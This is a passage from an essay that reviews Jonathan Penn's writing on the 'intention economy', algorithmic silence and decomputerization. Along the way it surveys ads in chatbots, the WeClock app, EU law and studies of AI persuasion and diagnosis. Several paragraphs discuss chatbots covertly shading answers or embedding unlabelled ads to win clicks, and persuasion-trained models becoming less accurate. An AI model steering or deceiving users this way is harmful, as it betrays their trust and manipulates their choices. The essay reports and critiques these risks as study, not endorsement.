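Chaudhary and Penn look for signs of this market in technical papers and executives' remarks rather than measuring it, and they say it was "more aspiration than reality" when they wrote. The University of Cambridge lists several of these signs. A product director at Shopify said in 2023 that chatbots were coming in "to explicitly get the user's intent". Nvidia's chief executive talked about using language models to work out intention and desire. Apple's App Intents, a tool for connecting apps to Siri, lets developers supply predictions of what someone might do later.

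Some of these signs are weaker than they look, because "intent" means different things to different engineers. In Apple's tool, an "intent" is basically an action that an app can perform, such as sending a message. Meta's Intentonomy, a 2021 dataset, sorts social-media pictures by the apparent motive for posting them. OpenAI asked in 2023 for data that "expresses human intention", but it was looking for better training text, and gave long-form writing and conversations as examples rather than disconnected snippets. Only the Shopify remark is plainly about selling.

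CICERO, a Meta system from 2022, is better evidence that the technique can work. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then reveal their moves simultaneously. CICERO predicts what each player is likely to do from the board and the conversation, chooses its own move, and writes messages to win support for it. Over 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average. But a Diplomacy player has a known goal and a limited list of legal moves, and a shopper has neither. *IntentionQA* (2024), a test of how well models understand shoppers' purposes, cited work in which models struggled to infer them. Models have improved enormously since then, so that result offers little reassurance.

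### The adverts arrive

Part of the forecast came true quickly, and some of it was under way before the paper appeared. In November 2024 Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* noted that Google was putting adverts into its AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results. Since December 2025 Meta has, in most countries, used what people say to its AI assistant to choose their adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees adverts for boots. This use of conversation as a commercial signal is much what Chaudhary and Penn predicted.

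OpenAI announced adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, promising to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not show advertisers anyone's conversations. In April it began charging advertisers by the click. In *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, Battelle (2026) argues that this will change ChatGPT, because advertisers can now compare it with Google and Meta, and OpenAI will have to alter it if the adverts perform badly. This is a prediction, and Battelle doesn't show that any answers have changed. Battelle also describes the chat data as "enclosed". Google is under pressure too, and its shares fell by more than 12% in a day in late October 2026, which Battelle puts down to investors seeing proof that AI answers threaten search.

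Advertisers who pay per click for an advert that matches a user's current conversation are buying something close to what Google has sold for over twenty years. Someone who types "flights to Lisbon" into a search box has declared an intention, and Google sells it. Battelle called Google's records a "database of intentions" in 2003. Chaudhary and Penn's market would need something more, such as bids on a forecast of next month's wishes or answers that steer users without telling them, and the adverts of 2026 aren't evidence of either.

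Shopping inside chatbots has gone less well. OpenAI built Instant Checkout to let people buy without leaving ChatGPT, but Digiday relays a report that the company was scaling it back, and Shopify has kept merchants' own checkouts at the centre of its system. In *Shopify opened the AI shopping floodgates. So far, not much has happened*, Sagan found that Shopify's move into AI shopping had had little effect so far, although many people already research their purchases with a chatbot.

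Giving honest advice can also conflict with selling advertising. People who ask a chatbot which vacuum cleaner to buy want to hear what is wrong with each one, and Mobile Dev Memo's *Affiliate links, personalized ads, and chatbot revenue optimization* points out that an honest answer may put them off clicking the advert beside it. A company that shades the answer to win the click risks losing its users' trust. This conflict slows the intention economy down, but it also explains why someone might build one covertly.

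### Does knowing someone make them easier to persuade?

Chaudhary and Penn's argument depends a good deal on "hyper-personalized manipulation". Naughton supports them with a 2015 study by David Stillwell and colleagues, which found that computers judged people's personalities from their digital footprints more accurately than friends and family did. Naughton thinks conversations reveal far more than those footprints. He's probably right, but being able to judge someone's personality doesn't mean being able to change their mind.

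The largest experiments suggest that personal details add little. In "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI", published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than one percentage point to the shift in opinion. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use the right strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded people mostly by packing the conversation with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

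Smaller studies give the forecast more support. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents facts such as the participant's age and politics. GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive in 64% of the cases where it and the humans differed in persuasiveness. But that result compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't isolate how much the facts helped GPT-4. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) studied marketing as well as politics, and found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personalities influenced them more than unmatched ones. None of these experiments gave a model years of someone's private conversations, which is what Chaudhary and Penn are worried about, so the question is still open.

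If training and instructions matter more than personal data, as the evidence so far suggests, a company doesn't need to know the tired woman very well. It needs her trust and a fluent model trained to sell. Mishra (2025), in *The Hammer Shapes the Mind*, a sympathetic response to the paper, calls the simulated care that wins such trust "artificial intimacy". Mills (2025), in *OpenAI looks to online advertising deal*, warned that people would find AI-driven adverts hard to spot, and an experiment by Brian Jay Tang and colleagues (2024) supports this. The researchers put adverts in chatbot answers for 179 participants, who had trouble noticing them and rated the unlabelled ones more highly. Once participants learned about the adverts, they found them manipulative. Labels therefore seem to matter more than limits on data, at least for a single conversation.

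### Is any of this new?

In *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, Conversable Economist is "only partially persuaded" that an intention economy differs from what came before. Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) had already described how business and politics manipulate desire. Chaudhary and Penn anticipate the objection and answer that language models can reach a "higher order" of intention than advertisers could, which is what people want to want. The distinction makes sense, but to show that it matters in practice, they would need to follow the same users for months and see whether their goals changed.

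Doc Searls, who writes about customers' power in markets, had already used "intention economy" in 2006 for nearly the opposite arrangement. In his example on ProjectVRM, a customer tells every car-rental company at once that he needs a four-wheel drive in Park City from 20 to 25 March, and lets them compete. Others still use the phrase hopefully. *Welcome to the Intention Economy* (Wilson-Beales, 2026), a report from the Tow-Knight Center, a journalism institute in New York, applies it to news services built around what a person is trying to find out.

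Searls thinks AI agents could make his version of the intention economy work. Advertisers spend money guessing what people want, and in ProjectVRM's *The Original and the Eventual Intention Economy* (2026) he takes up the argument that they wouldn't need to guess if an agent had a clear instruction and a budget. But this holds only if the customer owns and runs the agent, and he concedes that nobody has one like that yet. Chaudhary and Penn's version starts with the assistants people do have, which run inside the systems of very large companies.

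## What does he want from regulation and democratic oversight?

Penn's central proposal is that communities should keep some decisions free of algorithms altogether. He makes the case in *Algorithmic Silence* (2021), an essay in the *Journal of Social Computing* that begins with physics. Error and decay affect every physical system, including computers, so he concludes that "perfect automation is a fiction" and that somebody always has to feed the machine, watch it and repair it. He describes five kinds of work that people tend to overlook when they call a system automatic:

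- Ghost work is piecework that platforms pass off as the output of software. A Stanford team estimated that undergraduates would need nineteen years to build ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures for image recognition. With 49,000 online workers it took two and a half.
- Technical debt is the repair work that programmers leave for later when they take shortcuts. Google researchers warned that it builds up quickly in machine learning, where changing anything changes everything.
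- Intellectual debt, Jonathan Zittrain's term, grows when people rely on answers that nobody can explain. Medicine has some too, since doctors prescribe modafinil without knowing exactly why it works.
- Critique is the work of finding faults and arguing about them. Of seventy sets of recommendations on trustworthy AI from 2017–19, companies produced about a fifth, and governments and civil society about half.
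- Participatory labour is what users do for nothing, such as scanning their own shopping or proving to a website that they aren't robots.

His most striking figures are for Facebook, which had 12 content moderators for 120 million users in 2009 and at least 15,000 for 2.25 billion in 2019. The ratio rose from one moderator per ten million users to one per 150,000. Some of the increase must reflect Facebook deciding to moderate more, though, rather than the upkeep of its algorithms.

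The list is more useful than the physics. A dishwasher also needs loading and repairing, but people buy one because it saves more work than it makes. Penn cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that household appliances created new work for the people running the home, so a machine can make more work than it saves. But he has no total for the work saved or the work created. He asks for an audit of the labour behind AI tools, and without one his claim that automation eventually stops saving time is a hypothesis.

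### How critics become technocrats

The essay is aimed at other critics of technology as much as at companies. Suppose a council buys software to rank applicants for housing, and researchers show that it is biased. The council hires auditors, adopts a fairness standard and opens an online appeals system. Each step is sensible, but an applicant now has to deal with a score, an audit and an appeals system, and hardly anyone outside the profession can judge whether the standard is right. The critics have made themselves indispensable, though nobody elected them and no elected councillor has time to supervise them all.

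This is what Penn means when he warns that critics turn into technocrats by overlooking the "administrative density" of a digital society. He admits the problem is older than AI, since large democracies already depend on monetary experts whom voters can't oversee. This limits what his remedy can do. If the council scraps the software, housing officers will still apply a rulebook that few applicants have read. An applicant can argue with an officer face to face, which may be worth a great deal, but the power returns to officials, not to the public.

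### Rests in the music

Penn calls for algorithmic silence, which he defines as purposely keeping "highly abstract algorithmic methods" out of places where people make decisions. He doesn't think silence is enough by itself, and he wants a balance between digital and non-digital ways of deciding. He also wants to shift the burden of proof. Critics now have to show that a system does harm, often after it has been introduced. Penn would require its supporters to show beforehand why a community should accept it, and that it works without unpaid or badly paid people cleaning up after it.

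*Algorithmic Silence* gives two main real examples, the bans on facial recognition in American cities and the right to disconnect, which protects employees from work messages outside working hours. Penn adds the EU's Working Time Directive, which sets minimum rest periods. The bans fit his definition very well, but the other two don't, because an evening email isn't a decision system and the directive applies whether or not a workplace uses computers. Penn groups them because each puts a legal limit on how far a system can optimise people. Much ordinary labour law would count as algorithmic silence by that test, which makes the idea more familiar but vaguer.

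Penn says little about who should decide where the silences go. For facial recognition, it was mostly elected city councils. That is a respectable answer, but councils can reverse their decisions. New Orleans banned police use of the technology in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Penn also concedes that silence "could also be abused" but doesn't explain how. An agency that discriminates could, for example, reject statistical software that would expose the discrimination, and claim to be defending human judgement.

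### Hygiene

Three years later, in *The Next Tech Backlash Will Be About Hygiene*, Penn (2024) moved the argument from councils to households. By hygiene he means the conditions and habits that keep people healthy, and he treats every new AI product as a decision about them. He follows the physician Gabor Maté, who argues that stress now causes much of the harm that biology used to cause.

Penn calls digital tools "iatrogenic", a medical word for harm caused by the treatment itself. Ivan Illich made the idea famous in 1974 by arguing that the medical establishment had become a major threat to health. A dating app that leaves a lonely person lonelier would be iatrogenic. But Penn also lists financial fraud and the climate crisis, which the word doesn't fit. Someone who loses their savings to a scammer with a cloned voice wasn't using the tool that harmed them, so using it less wouldn't help.

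Penn wants ordinary people to work out an etiquette for where AI is and isn't welcome. This kind of regulation, he writes, won't need to be led by "bureaucrats in Washington, Brussels or Beijing". He points to cars with knobs instead of screens and cafés that discourage laptops, and imagines a "Home" mode on phones that lets through only friends and family. He calls the general approach decomputerization, a deliberate reduction in society's dependence on digital systems. The writer Ben Tarnoff had used the word in 2019. Penn draws historical support from Lorraine Daston's account of eighteenth-century Paris, where the police told citizens to sweep their steps by seven each morning and the citizens refused.

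His other historical example suggests the opposite. Penn says Britain's Ten Hours Movement won protection for children in 1833, women in 1844 and men in 1847. Parliament passed an Act in each of those years, and the 1833 Act created factory inspectors. The 1847 Act limited the hours of women and young people, and men benefited indirectly because mills were hard to run without the women and young people. Campaigners applied the pressure, but they needed the state to make mill owners obey. Workers need the state with AI too, because etiquette won't help an employee whose manager insists on the software.

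The essay also predicts that ecological limits will settle the contest between "digital-first" and "ecology-first". Penn cites research suggesting that data centres for large-scale AI could use up to 21% of the world's electricity by 2030. He puts the share at the time of writing at around 1–3%, so reaching 21% would require at least a sevenfold rise in six years. The water disputes he mentions in Taipei and Monterrey support his argument better than a worst-case global estimate does.

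### Counting hours with WeClock

Penn's practical work has gone into giving workers digital tools, which is slightly at odds with a call to decomputerize. In 2019 he co-edited a review of digital tools for trade unions, published by UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Connective Action* (2019), the review's guiding question was how unions and young workers could use technology to improve young workers' jobs and their voice at work.

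The same federation, UNI Global Union, was then developing an app. In *redefining work* (2019), its Young Workers' Lab compared the app to a fitness tracker for the working day and described how a union might use it where staff seemed close to burning out. The union and its members would agree on what to measure, such as rest breaks, and for how long, say three weeks. Members would consent to their phones recording when they moved and when the screen was on. At the end, each member would see their own data and choose whether to share it anonymously, keep it or delete it.

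The app, WeClock, came out in a test version in July 2020. The Berkman Klein Center credits Penn as a co-developer. *Clocking big tech*, an account by the British union Bectu, names Christina Colclough as the team's leader and the Guardian Project, a privacy group, as the developer, so it isn't clear how much of the work was Penn's. Facebook banned the app from its platform soon after the launch, then reversed the ban after talking to the developers.

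There is some evidence that people have used the app, though none of it shows that the app changed anyone's pay. Bectu's *Workers taking control of our own data* reports that its parent union, Prospect, helped test it. Dan Calacci, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who helped create the app, told the Internet Health Report (2022) about pilots with several American unions and a workshop for union leaders in the Global South on gathering evidence of wage theft. Fairwork, a research project at Oxford, recommends the app to gig workers.

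Ming, Tolera and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test, described in *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work*. They adapted WeClock for home care workers in New York State, and 14 of them used it, most for between four and eight weeks. The workers' 138 journal entries recorded 36 bus or taxi fares and 19 times when they arrived early or left late. One worker's tracked hours and paid hours differed by about 30 minutes. Another noticed, while uploading her pay slips, that she hadn't received overtime for a holiday.

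These are small sums, and the data didn't give anyone the power to recover larger ones. "I can't defend myself," one worker said, adding that she would need somebody. Organisers thought they would need records from hundreds of workers to persuade policymakers, and one worried that people who had reported a problem would feel they had already done their part. The location tracking was also unreliable, so workers had to fill in gaps by hand, the sort of unpaid digital chore that Penn complained about in 2021. He could fairly reply that these workers chose to do them, and many enjoyed the journal.

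European law may soon make some of this self-tracking unnecessary. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until December 2026 to write into national law, gives people who work through platforms a right to their data. *Negotiating the Algorithm* (2025), a manual from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), urges unions to help workers obtain and analyse this data, and notes that it can also help show that someone is really an employee. But the digital-rights group EFF warns that the directive "isn't self-enforcing", because workers can rarely take an employer to court alone. A legal right that unions help workers use seems more promising than an app or an etiquette.

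### Charters and elections

Penn's clearest reason for distrusting companies that govern themselves is his parallel with colonial corporations. The East India Company shows the danger, though the example is not his. Its royal charter of 1600 gave it a trading monopoly and let it make its own bylaws, and later charters let it wage war. Parliament didn't seriously try to regulate it until 1773, when the company already ruled Bengal. A government that expects to gain from a company's growth has a reason to put off restraining it. AI companies have no armies or territory, so the parallel is with the government's incentives, not the scale of the violence.

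In December 2024 he asked for regulation more directly, though he didn't name a rule he wanted. "Unless regulated," he told the University of Cambridge, the intention economy would become "a gold rush" for those who steer and sell human intentions. He wanted people to consider its effects on free elections, a free press and fair competition before the harm was done. He also said these developments weren't necessarily bad, and that public awareness was the key to avoiding the wrong path.

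The EU already had a rule that comes close. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The tired woman whose chatbot nudges her into buying a cinema ticket may well have been manipulated, but an unwanted cinema trip isn't significant harm. The Act's preamble adds that ordinary lawful advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself. So the ban would probably cover a chatbot that talked a gambler into financial ruin, but not a market that made a few pounds from each of a hundred million people.

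Elections have more protection. Since October 2025, another EU regulation has required political advertisers to get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online, and has banned profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions. A party therefore can't simply buy a list of wavering voters compiled from their chats. But the regulation covers only political advertising, so it probably wouldn't apply to a company that tilted its chatbot's answers for its own reasons. Neither law does much to protect the press or competition, the other two things Penn named.

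### When the machine does better

Refusing a tool does little harm when the tool is bad. In *Algorithmic Silence* Penn doubted that much of AI's "prediction" was real, and wrote of "a meaningful drop in the cost to feign prediction". That doubt has not held up well in medicine. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science*, which Microsoft AI describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If those results carried over to a real clinic, keeping the system out would mean 33 more wrong diagnoses in every hundred typical emergencies.

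Simulated patients don't get frightened or forget their pills, and diagnosis is only part of care. Penn's medical evidence is about the other parts. He cites a study in which removing the computer from the examination room and giving doctors human assistants cut burnout from 53% to 13%, and another that linked an extra minute with an expert to an 18% lower chance of readmission. But he takes both studies from Eric Topol, a cardiologist whose main argument is that AI could free doctors to spend more time with patients. A hospital could relieve its doctors of typing and still have a machine check their diagnoses.

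His burden-of-proof rule can partly accommodate the Microsoft result, since a controlled comparison with physicians is the sort of proof he asks enthusiasts for. But he also wants them to show that a system doesn't rely on hidden, badly paid labour, and its accuracy can't show that. He doesn't say what a hospital should do with a system that saves lives but relies on such labour. It would surely be better to use the system and pay the workers properly. Waiting for evidence also harms the patients whom doctors misdiagnose in the meantime.

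A demand for proof also tends to favour big companies. If the necessary studies cost £5 million, a firm with a hundred million users pays 5p per user, while a firm with a hundred thousand pays £50. An outright ban avoids this problem because it costs about the same to obey whatever a company's size. Penn's call for bans may therefore be fairer to small firms than his demand for proof, even though the latter sounds more moderate.

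### Silence or antitrust?

In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued that the central problem was a few companies' hold on data, computing power and markets, and it treated competition law as one of the main remedies. It agrees with Penn that companies should have to show they aren't doing harm. School bans on chatbots are compatible with antitrust, but only antitrust would address the concentration of power that Penn describes in his history of the field, because a ban doesn't change who owns the cloud. Splitting up a cloud company wouldn't make anyone's life quieter, though, and might produce more chatbots competing for the same children.

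Neither *Algorithmic Silence* nor the hygiene essay takes a position on antitrust, licensing powerful models or publicly owned computing, and he is not known to have taken one in any talk or interview from 2025 or 2026. He may hold views he hasn't published. His worry about "fair market competition" suggests some sympathy with antitrust. His complaint that citizen juries and government-run data trusts leave the public paying for automation's failures suggests he would ask who pays for public computing. He is also not known to have said whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest statement is a remark in *Algorithmic Silence* that characters like the Terminator give people the wrong picture of automation, because people then look for a single villain when the damage comes from a great many small systems, each taking a little of their time.
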